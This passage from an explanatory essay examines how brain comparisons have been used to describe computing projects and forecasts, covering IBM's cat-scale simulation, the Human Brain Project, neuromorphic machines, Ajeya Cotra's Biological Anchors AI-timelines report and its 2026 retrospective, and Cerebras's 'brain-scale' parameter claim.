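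Markram's fourth objection was that the simulation was "light years away from a cat brain" and not even close to an ant's in complexity. He didn't say how he measured complexity, so this is another loose comparison with an animal. It works much better as a statement about capability, since an ant can find food and its way home, whereas IBM's network had no senses and no body. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that nobody at the time could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

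Fifteen years later, this had become at least partly possible. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly with more than 125,000 point neurons, connected according to a map of a real fly's brain with about 50 million synapses. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. IBM's network had more than 10,000 times as many neurons, but its wiring followed only general statistics. The fly model suggests that simple neurons can reproduce some behaviour if the connections are right, which counts against both Markram's first objection and IBM's emphasis on size.

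Markram also wrote that no qualified neuroscientist would agree that the simulation was close to a cat's brain. He was probably right, but Modha had not claimed that it was close. In Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski judged that the large simulations from both groups resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy far more than anything a cat does. The simulations lacked a cerebellum, which organises movement, and an amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

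Finally, Markram objected to IBM's talk of "reverse engineering" the brain and to the sequence of mouse, rat and cat, which he called a stunt "to ride on Blue Brain". Modha had written that his field aims to engineer the mind by reverse engineering the brain. But reverse engineering something means finding out how it works, and a network wired by statistics cannot reveal much about how a cat's brain recognises a mouse.

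Markram was mostly right to object to the word "cat", but his accusation of fraud was unsound because the team had described its neurons and wiring openly. IBM did mislead the public with the press release and its use of an animal as a unit of size, which together led many people to expect far more than the paper supported.

Markram was also a rival. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Sebastian Seung, another neuroscientist, says that Markram and IBM began as partners in 2005 and fell out after Modha started a competing project. Seung granted that Blue Brain's neurons were more realistic, but thought the letter cast doubt on Markram's work too. He argued that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain, and that Blue Brain had no clear test of success either.

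### From 4.5% of a brain to a human number of synapses

*IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (Fischetti, 2011) reported that IBM had simulated 4.5% of the human brain's neurons and synapses, and had "completely" simulated the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat. Modha had already given the 4.5% figure in his original 2009 blog post about the same simulation, and had said that it referred to the cortex. The 2011 article made the figure sound like new progress.

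The article puts the human brain at 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses, so IBM's simulation, with 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses, had 4.5% of each. But 20 billion is roughly the number of neurons in the human cortex. The whole brain has 86 billion, and 900 million is only about 1% of that. In 2013, a team led by Markus Diesmann used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, which Quartz described as about 1% as many as in the human brain. The two simulations were nearly the same size, but one was described as 4.5% of a human brain and the other as 1% because the people describing them divided by different totals.

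IBM's next simulation was much larger. Its engineers were designing TrueNorth, a chip that places artificial neurons next to their memory, and they wrote a program called Compass to test networks of these chips before building them. In *Compass*, Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012) reported a run with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses. A single sentence in the paper gave three comparisons, any of which could have made a headline: the simulation had three times as many neurons as the human cortex, about as many synapses as a monkey's cortex, and 8% as many synapses as a human's.

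In November 2012 the team ran a larger simulation on 1.5 million processor cores of the Sequoia supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore. *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reported 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. The title is DARPA's target number of synapses, 100 trillion, which the paper supported with two textbook estimates for the human brain, 60 trillion and 240 trillion. The simulation's total falls between those estimates, but it is only about 14% of the 1,000 trillion at the top of the range in Kandel's textbook.

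To match the number of synapses in a human brain, the team needed about six times as many neurons as the brain has, because each TrueNorth neuron has only 256 synapses. By the team's own figure, a neuron in the brain has around 10,000. The synapses were also much simpler than those in C2, where each had its own adjustable strength. In Compass, each synapse was a single bit that recorded whether a connection existed. All 137 trillion synapses therefore took up about 17 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive today.

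The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so each run, which covered half a second of simulated time, took about 13 minutes. The team arranged the network according to a map of long-distance connections in the macaque brain, let it produce spikes, and measured how the running time changed as they added processors. The network carried out no task. Modha (2012), in *10^14*, listed tasks for which his group had used Compass, including recognising characters, classifying images and sounds, and steering robots. These were separate demonstrations of what TrueNorth chips could do, so they provide no evidence that a network with a human number of synapses has human abilities.

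This time, IBM's report and Modha's blog both state near the top that the team had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain. Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012) repeated the disclaimer, but called the work "the most powerful brain simulation ever" and gave it 10 billion neurons, which was DARPA's target. The simulation actually had 530 billion, six times as many as a person, which ought to have made it very intelligent if neuron counts mean much.

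Modha's forecast for 2019 was too early. In 2022, Frontier became the first supercomputer to reach 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard benchmark. When Modha (2019) looked back on a decade of work, the largest TrueNorth computer had 64 million neurons in hardware, slightly more than the rat-scale simulation of 2007. It was useful as a low-power machine for tasks like recognising images, the kind of machine SyNAPSE had set out to build.

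### Markram's own promise

A few months before he wrote his letter, Markram had made a much bolder claim than Modha's. In a TED talk in July 2009, he said that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years and that, if the effort succeeded, he would send a hologram to talk to the TED audience. He told IEEE Spectrum that Blue Brain would one day search the internet by itself, "like a Pinocchio". According to an interviewer's later account in Scientific American, he also said that a full simulation would "have a consciousness" and speak languages.

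Markram predicted a simulation's abilities from its biological detail, whereas Modha had explicitly declined to predict them from its size. Markram reasoned that a simulation that copied the parts of a brain faithfully enough would have the brain's abilities. This argument is better than a comparison of neuron counts, because a perfect copy of everything that matters in a brain should do what the brain does. But nobody knew which details mattered, and nobody had measured them for most of the brain.

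Seung thought the biggest gap was the wiring. Blue Brain had good models of individual neurons but no map of how real ones connect, so it placed synapses more or less at random where simulated branches touched. Neuroscientists had already found real circuits that break this rule. Seung also cited the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers had mapped all the connections among its roughly 300 neurons, but nobody had come close to simulating the whole nervous system because they did not understand the individual neurons and synapses well enough. Simulating 300 neurons does not require a supercomputer, so computing power was not what prevented a worm simulation, and it could not be the main obstacle to simulating a person.

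Many other neuroscientists found the approach "implausible to the point of absurdity" from the start, according to ArtsJournal's *Ten Years Ago A Neuroscientist Said He Could Build A Human Brain*. The European Commission still chose Markram's proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of its two flagship research programmes in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

### The Human Brain Project

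The scientists involved soon disagreed about the project's purpose. Markram wanted to gather existing data and build the simulation from the bottom up. Many others thought neuroscience first needed more experiments and better theories about how the brain produces behaviour. An essay in the magazine Inference criticises the bottom-up method. Researchers would take numbers from published papers, turn printed graphs back into equations, and adjust the results until the model matched the experiments. A program that predicted unknown connections in rat cortex was correct about 80% of the time. The essay argues that errors in the modelled neurons would spread to every circuit built from them.

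The dispute became public in July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped a neuroscience subproject and its 18 laboratories from their plan for the next round of funding. More than 800 people eventually signed an open letter asking the Commission for a formal review. If the review failed, they wanted the Commission to give the money to neuroscience more broadly.

Mediators who examined the project largely agreed with the critics about how Markram and his colleagues were running it. In early 2015, the project's board voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee, which included Markram. Katrin Amunts, who maps the human brain at the Jülich research centre in Germany, became scientific director in 2016. Under the new leadership, the project focused more on shared tools and data, and there was less talk of simulating a complete brain.

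Markram continued with Blue Brain. In 2015 his group published its most detailed simulation so far, of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons. His self-imposed ten-year deadline passed in July 2019, and Orbiter wrote that he "did not succeed."

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, having spent less than its planned budget. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* gives the total as €607 million, including contributions from partners, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit* (2023) puts the European Union's share at more than €400 million. Over 500 researchers at 155 institutions took part, producing more than 3,000 publications.

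They had also produced things that people use. EBRAINS is an online platform where scientists can share brain data and run simulations, and a reporter for the journal Nature, speaking on Marketplace, called it perhaps the project's most important outcome. Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project celebrates successful completion* (2023) describes personalised models of patients' brains that help surgeons predict whether an operation will work, and SpiNNaker2, a brain-inspired computer that a company in Dresden now sells for AI. The European Commission also cites a technology from Amsterdam that restores some sight to blind people.

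It is hard to know whether this was worth €607 million, because that depends on what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. The project produced what a large neuroscience programme would produce, but it did not simulate a human brain. Because it never had an agreed test of success, its supporters and critics could disagree about whether it had succeeded even when they were judging the same results.

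### An owl and a macaque

More recently, manufacturers have compared neuromorphic computers, rather than simulations, to animal brains. The chips in these computers imitate some features of nerve cells. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and their artificial neurons communicate by spikes, so idle parts use little power.

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a machine it built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It has 1,152 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel said the machine's neuron capacity was roughly equal to that of an owl's brain or the cortex of a capuchin monkey. Capuchins crack nuts with stones and owls don't, so even if the count is right for both animals, nobody can infer from it which skills to expect. Intel also said it had not designed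 Hala Point to model brains. The results it published concerned speed and energy efficiency, and Sandia planned to use the machine for scientific computing research.

Zhejiang University in China followed in August 2025 with Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2,000 watts. The university said it had close to as many neurons as a macaque. A macaque has about 1.7 billion neurons in its cortex but more than 6 billion in its whole brain, so the comparison works only for the cortex. The developers used the machine to simulate the brains of several animals at different sizes. They also ran a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on it, which wrote text and solved mathematical problems, things no macaque can do. The model learned these skills in training and can do the same things on ordinary chips.

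The animals also look quite different when synapses are counted:

| Machine or simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's C2, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 5,500 | Cat's cortex |
| IBM's Compass, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 256 | Synapses in a human brain |
| Hala Point, 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 110 | Owl's brain or capuchin's cortex |
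| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | 2 billion | 100 billion | 50 | Macaque's brain |

Darwin Monkey has about a ninetieth as many synapses as IBM's cat-scale simulation, and less than a hundredth of the 16 trillion that Preissl and colleagues considered comparable to a monkey's cortex. IBM based its 2012 comparison on synapses because DARPA had set a target for them, while Intel and Zhejiang University based theirs on neurons. A designer can reach a large neuron count by giving each neuron few connections.

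The missing connections matter to neuroscientists because a network with fewer connections may behave differently. *Constructive community race* (2025) describes how the standard test for neuromorphic computers became a model of less than one square millimetre of cortex, in which every neuron has a realistic number of connections. Engineers competed to run it, and within a few years their machines were simulating it faster than real time with much less energy. This is an improvement on IBM's cat-scale simulation, which took minutes to simulate each second, but the model covers far less cortex than a cat has.

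## The Biological Anchors forecast and what it got wrong

Moravec had no way to work out how much training a human-level AI would need. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's survey, tried to supply one. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which Cotra meant a system that would raise economic growth from 3% a year to roughly 30%.

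According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra's report gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gives rounder figures for the same forecast, about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

These are dates by which somebody could afford to train such a system. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra treated computing power as the key bottleneck, so the forecast uses the date when there is enough of it as a proxy for the date when the system arrives.

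Cotra was far more open about her figures than IBM was in its press release about the cat-scale simulation. She released the report as a draft, with her code and spreadsheets, so anyone could change the inputs. In the announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share only the graphs.

### From a brain to a training run

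Cotra started from a brain-compute estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP/s, to run at human speed, since engineered systems tend to be less efficient than biological ones. She then used the usual ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks to calculate that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

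Larger models need more training data. Cotra estimated how much more from experiments on existing networks, and combined the pieces in one formula:

Training compute = FLOP/s of the model × seconds per trial × number of trials

Number of trials = 1,700 × (number of parameters)^0.8

(The values 1,700 and 0.8 come from one of her worked examples. In the full model she used a range for each.)

The length of a trial, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is roughly how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word in a text can be scored immediately. But Cotra thought a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that each test of this ability during evolution may have taken an animal's whole lifetime. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon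 length her biggest source of uncertainty.

With trials of one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the formula gives:

10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 = about 2 × 10^38 FLOP

This is more than 10^14 times the training compute of GPT-3. If a trial takes only half a minute, the result is a million times smaller.

### The six anchors

Cotra set up three versions of the calculation, with short, medium and long trial lengths, or "horizons", and added three estimates based on other biological quantities. She called all six "anchors", gave each a probability distribution, and combined the distributions using weights.

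| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation one brain does by age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Model somewhat larger than a brain, typical trial of 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, trials of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Model somewhat larger than a brain, typical trial of 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
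| Long horizon | Model somewhat larger than a brain, typical trial of a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case she assumed there would be no transformative AI this century.

For the evolution anchor, the strangest of the six, Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system that does 10,000 FLOP/s. She also assumed that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, their nervous systems would have done 10^41 FLOP in total.

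The lifetime anchor could easily have been used for hype. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI could therefore have announced in 2020 that GPT-3 had already done nearly a third of the computation a person does to reach full adult ability. Cotra considered this comparison but argued against relying on it. She pointed out that GPT-3 had read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language.

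### The choices the method leaves open

The highest median in the table is 10^13 times the lowest, so the forecast depends heavily on which anchors are included. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a review of an early draft, the economist David Roodman aimed his main criticism at the report's "ecumenical" approach.

The weights are judgements too. Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that the amount of computation given by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but she could see how someone else might say one-third. That person's median would be above the long-horizon anchor and thousands of times higher than the medium-horizon estimate, to which Cotra gave the most weight.

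Cotra also had to decide how far to move each anchor from its biological starting point. She multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000, a factor she says she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". She then lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that if so little were enough, somebody would already have trained a transformative model. This raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28. She did not adjust the evolution anchor, although she thought engineers could improve on evolution in fairly obvious ways. She admitted that this was an "easy fudge" to make up for things she might have left out.

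To judge how efficient a model would be compared with a brain, Cotra drew partly on comparisons between other technologies and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. A forecaster needs to know how good AI methods are now, and can't learn that by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys.

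As a rough check on the framework, Cotra noted that it implied the AI models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what people could see. It is hard to say what would have been inconsistent, because GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which no mouse can do, but could not find a flower, which bees can.

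*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports on a tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave estimates from which the organisers could infer inputs to Cotra's model. Their answers differed substantially from hers on hardware costs, how much companies would spend, and how fast algorithms would improve.

### How far one input moves the date

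Cotra turned an amount of computation into a date by projecting how fast computing would get cheaper, how much developers would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. These three projections determine how fast effective compute grows, which is training compute multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficiently algorithms now use it.

A simplified version of her calculation starts with GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and assumes that effective compute grows by the same factor every year:

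Years needed = log(compute required ÷ 3 × 10^23) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

For the medium-horizon anchor, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10^11. This would take 28 years at 2.5-fold growth a year, the rate in a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that extended Cotra's. It would take 11 years at 10.7-fold growth a year, which is a later estimate of the actual rate.

| Anchor | Date at 2.5-fold growth a year | Date at 10.7-fold growth a year |
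|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2031 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2039 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2064 | 2037 |

The later dates in both columns are too early, because spending on AI cannot outgrow the world economy for ever. But the table still shows that the rate matters more than the choice of anchor. The choice of anchor moves the date by 33 years at the slower rate, but by only 13 at the faster rate. Even the evolution anchor gives an earlier date at the faster rate than the short-horizon anchor does at the slower one.

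The brain-compute estimate matters less than either. If Cotra had assumed a model as efficient as the brain, the estimated training compute would have fallen by a factor of nearly 100, since a smaller model also needs fewer trials. At the slower rate, that would bring the date forward by about five years. The growth rate, which has nothing to do with biology, did more to determine the date than the comparisons with brains and worms that critics have put much of their effort into.

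### The 2026 retrospective

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) looked back at the forecast after nearly six years. He gave Cotra a lot of credit for expecting AI to improve mainly through more computation when many people did not, and for coming close on how much companies would be willing to spend. But her date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him, and in 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

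His explanation is that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year. Each year, developers had 3.6 times as much computing power for training, and better algorithms made each operation about three times as productive. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth. This looks like a slip, because 3.6 is his own figure for the observed growth in computing power alone. *Takeoff speeds update* (John Crox, 2025), from which Alexander took his numbers, puts the rate in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold, so the forecasting error was larger than Alexander's comparison suggests.

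Algorithmic progress accounts for the largest part of the forecast's error. Biological Anchors projected that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Correcting only that figure raises annual growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 5.8-fold, which moves the medium-horizon date from 2048 to 2034.

Cotra wrote in the report that she had done "very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. They trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 network, and recorded the computation this took. The newest network needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

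Cotra then assumed slower progress than this, with halving times of two to three and a half years depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a clear benchmark such as image recognition, but could not test improvements on a transformative model that did not yet exist. The argument was sensible but made the estimate worse. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

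Even the corrected figure is uncertain. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates that algorithms improve about 4.5-fold a year, but suggests the rate could be 6.3-fold if some improvements help more as models get larger.

In Crox's account, putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's model brings its date forward from 2040 only to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander reports. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the effective compute required for full automation of the economy from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Crox based this cut on a judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a figure Crox says is hard to support with evidence. The corrected forecast therefore depends on a new number that is easy to adjust, and by 2025 many people in AI already expected the date it gives.

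Some readers had noticed the weak input much earlier. A blogger called Nostalgebraist mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values, not ranges, for the improvement of algorithms and the price of computing. With his own inputs he got a median of 2036. A range for algorithmic progress would have widened the forecast and given more probability to early dates. The forecast looks worst on those dates because, by Alexander's account, Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely.

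### Arguments over the method

Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky's essay in December 2021. He was sympathetic to parts of it, but said most of it attacked assumptions Cotra had explicitly said she was not making about how developers would build transformative AI and how directly her compute estimates determined its date.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky called the report the most informative forecast he knew of, while conceding that its many assumptions counted against it. His later *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the report, putting limits on the date. If known methods would work by a certain year given enough computation, a better method can only make the date earlier.

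Treating the forecast as an outer limit is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can calculate from the brain the year human-level AI will arrive. It also fits the corrected dates, which are earlier than 2052. But a limit thirty years away is little help to someone deciding what to do in the next ten years, and Cotra had published probabilities for those years as well.

Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that using only the anchor based on the human brain, with trials lasting hours to days, barely changes the result. He also thinks Cotra's assumption that progress would be smooth and measurable has mostly proved correct. Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make such calculations obsolete, and in Alexander's view none had appeared by early 2026.

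Three days later, a critic on the online forum LessWrong rejected this defence. The critic argued that rough estimates work when each number is wrong by a factor of about two, because the errors partly offset each other, but not when one number has no connection to the question. In the critic's view, the computation done by nematodes has no bearing on how much computation it takes to train an AI, so a method that produces such a number should make people doubt its other numbers too. The critic gave the example of an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth by averaging in a small chance of the Second Coming and a small chance of aliens arriving with advanced technology, and said that any government would want to replace that economist even if the two extremes balanced out.

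The analogy is an unfair criticism of the medium-horizon anchor, which does not depend on worms. It is a better objection to the claim that using six anchors made the forecast more robust. If five of them can be removed without changing the answer, they added little evidence for it, although they did show how uncertain Cotra was.

The critic also argued that the new approach Yudkowsky described had arrived. Starting in 2024, developers improved models greatly by letting them reason at length before answering, which uses more computation when a model runs, not only when it trains. Alexander considers this a deviation from the trend that is too small to explain the error. Another participant partly agreed with him, arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

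Finally, the critic held that a forecast should be judged by whether it was right, and that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong. Yudkowsky did expect AI sooner than Cotra, but he gave few numbers, and one of them, even odds on 2030 in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, was not entirely serious. So his better record on the date is weak evidence that nobody should attempt the calculation, especially since replacing one badly researched input removes much of its error.

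### Whether the conclusion came first

A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suggested that the forecast's figure for algorithms might not be the real cause of its error, and that social pressure could have more or less settled the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had started with the right figure, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit.

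Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into it. He said the study Cotra used was the only attempt to measure algorithmic progress at the time, so she had little room to choose another value. Even if she had adjusted its result in the other direction, her date would still have been far too late.

The commenter was not quite right about the study, because Cotra mentions a second one in her report, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She decided not to examine it in detail because most of it predated modern AI. This doesn't help the commenter's case, because Cotra's colleague Paul Christiano, who knew the results, thought they showed similar or slightly slower progress, so using them would have made the date later still.

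The commenter had a better argument, based on Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040. She listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She also wrote that most of them came from thinking and talking to people, not from events in the world. So in 2020 there were already several reasonable ways to get an earlier date, regardless of the literature on algorithms. The commenter admitted that the theory is worryingly hard to test, and that Cotra changed her mind before ChatGPT made short forecasts much more popular.

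Cotra's individual choices moved her forecast in both directions. She raised the lifetime anchor, left the evolution anchor high and assumed slower progress in algorithms, all of which made the date later. But she also assumed that a model would need only ten times the brain's computing power, which made the date earlier. Ten was at the low end of the range from Christiano's comparison of technologies with their natural counterparts, which suggested that machines typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

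In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky makes the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy and its allies reached their beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive by invalid means, promoted them over saner ones and let them control funding. If he is right, a forecast date that was too late made work on the dangers of AI look less urgent than it was. Moving the date in Cotra's forecast even later would have made the forecast worse, though people who distrust comparisons with the brain as hype might want to make that correction to every such forecast.

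Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who had defended Moravec's record, called the report the best thing anyone had written on the subject when it came out. He recalls that at the time he changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought right and got a median of about 2030. Someone later asked him why he didn't admit that people start with an intuition and then choose inputs to match it, if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

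## Cerebras's brain-scale computer and the 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4

On 24 August 2021 Cerebras, a Californian company that makes AI chips, announced a "brain-scale" computer designed to store models with up to 120 trillion parameters, more than a third as many as Cotra had expected a transformative model to have. Cerebras had not trained a model of that size. The same month, its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told a journalist that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, would have about 100 trillion parameters. Within eighteen months, millions of people had seen social media posts that presented his figure as fact.

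### What Cerebras announced

In its press release, Cerebras (2021) said that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and that the largest AI clusters had so far reached about 1% of this, or "about 1 trillion synapse equivalents, called parameters". The company said that a single CS-2, a computer the size of a dorm-room refrigerator, could now support models of up to 120 trillion parameters.

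Counting parameters as "synapse equivalents" treats a loose similarity as a unit of measurement. If one parameter equals one synapse, a model with 120 trillion parameters is larger than a brain by definition. Cerebras also used the lowest of the common synapse counts. By Stone's count of 600 trillion, the same model would have 20% as many parameters as a brain has synapses.

The engineering was a real advance. No ordinary chip has enough memory for a very large model, so engineers have to split the model across hundreds or thousands of chips, which can take months to get right. Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer, and in 2021 it introduced a method called weight streaming. The parameters stay in a separate storage unit, MemoryX, which sends them to the chip one layer of the network at a time. The chip does the arithmetic for each layer in turn, then works backwards through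 the layers and sends the changes to MemoryX, which updates the parameters.

Since the chip never has to hold the whole model, the largest model that a CS-2 can "support" depends mainly on how much storage is attached to it. Cerebras arrived at 120 trillion parameters by designing a MemoryX with up to 2.4 petabytes (2,400 terabytes) of storage, or 20 bytes per parameter. A parameter usually takes four bytes or fewer, but during training the computer has to store other numbers with it, such as a running average of its recent changes.

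### Whether anyone trained a model that large

Storing a model is only a small part of training it. A model with 120 trillion parameters is nearly 700 times as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training it on the same text would take nearly 700 times as many operations, or about 2 × 10^26. Cerebras rates the CS-2's successor at 1.25 × 10^17 FLOP/s and says it is twice as fast as the CS-2, so a CS-2 does about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at best. At that speed, one CS-2 would take more than a century to train the model.

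Cerebras also planned clusters of up to 192 machines, the largest of which could do the same job in about seven months, running constantly at full speed. But a model that large would probably need far more text than GPT-3 to make good use of its size. By a rule of thumb that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, it should be trained on about 8,000 times as much text as GPT-3, which would take even 192 machines more than 4,000 years.

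Cerebras did not say that it had trained such a model, and its engineers described the system more precisely than its press release did. *Multi-Million Core, Multi-Wafer AI Cluster* (Lie, 2021), which co-founder Sean Lie presented at a chip conference on the day of the announcement, described the 120 trillion as "parameter capacity". Lie showed measurements for single layers of a network, including one the size of a layer in GPT-3. His chart of how fast large clusters would train whole models was labelled a projection. On his last slides he invited the audience to imagine training GPT-3 in a day and a model with 1 trillion parameters, less than a hundredth of the advertised size, over a long weekend.

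ZDNet reported that the 120-trillion-parameter network was a synthetic one that Cerebras had made for internal testing. *Wafer Scale to ‘Brain-Scale’* (Trader, 2021) reported that the company had layers of GPT-3 running on the CS-2, and that Feldman thought clusters of 16 or 32 machines were a realistic near-term goal.

Few readers of the general technology press would have learned this. VentureBeat told readers that "the more parameters, the more sophisticated the AI model", and Cerebras had encouraged this view by including a similar statement from a customer in its release. TechRadar's *The world's largest chip is creating AI networks* went further, claiming in its headline that the chip was creating networks larger than the human brain. Journalists had also exaggerated IBM's cat-scale simulation, but IBM had run a simulation, whereas Cerebras had not run a brain-scale network.

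Cerebras's later figures make it very unlikely that anyone trained a model of this size on a CS-2. When it introduced the next machine, the CS-3, Cerebras (2024) wrote that CS-2 clusters had supported MemoryX units of 1.5 and 12 terabytes. The larger unit has 1/200 of the 2.4 petabytes announced in 2021. At 20 bytes per parameter, it could hold 600 billion parameters, which is 0.6% of the 100 trillion that Cerebras equated with a brain.

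The company also began to allow more memory for each parameter:

| Date | Machine | Memory | Parameters | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | CS-2, as announced | 2,400 TB | 120 trillion | 20 |
| March 2024 | CS-3, largest option | 1,200 TB | 24 trillion | 50 |
| December 2024 | CS-3, as used in a test | 55 TB | 1 trillion | 55 |

The 2021 ratio could be right, because the memory needed depends on the training method and the precision of the stored numbers. But at 50 bytes per parameter, 2.4 petabytes would hold only 48 trillion parameters. That is fewer than even the lowest count of the brain's synapses, so Cerebras could not have called the machine brain-scale.

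The models actually trained on Cerebras machines were far smaller. In June 2022 the company announced a record for the largest model trained on a single device, at 20 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE (2022) named two others that the CS-2 could train, with 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters. Later examples from Cerebras (2024) include Jais-30B, an Arabic language model with 30 billion parameters, and BTLM-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that outperformed many models with 7 billion.

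In the test in the last row of the table, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories started to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on one CS-3, which Cerebras (2024) called a "groundbreaking achievement." They ran the first steps of training, saw the model's errors decrease, and then did the same on 16 machines. The test came more than three years after Cerebras had announced support for a model 120 times as large.

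When Cerebras (2026) launched the CS-4 in August 2026, its announcement no longer mentioned the brain. The company gave a capacity of more than 50 trillion parameters and mostly emphasized how fast the machine runs existing models, a claim customers can check for themselves.

### How the number became attached to GPT-4

In August 2021, Feldman told Wired, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years. His figure was a secondhand estimate, and it was convenient for him because his company had just announced a machine with room for 120 trillion parameters.

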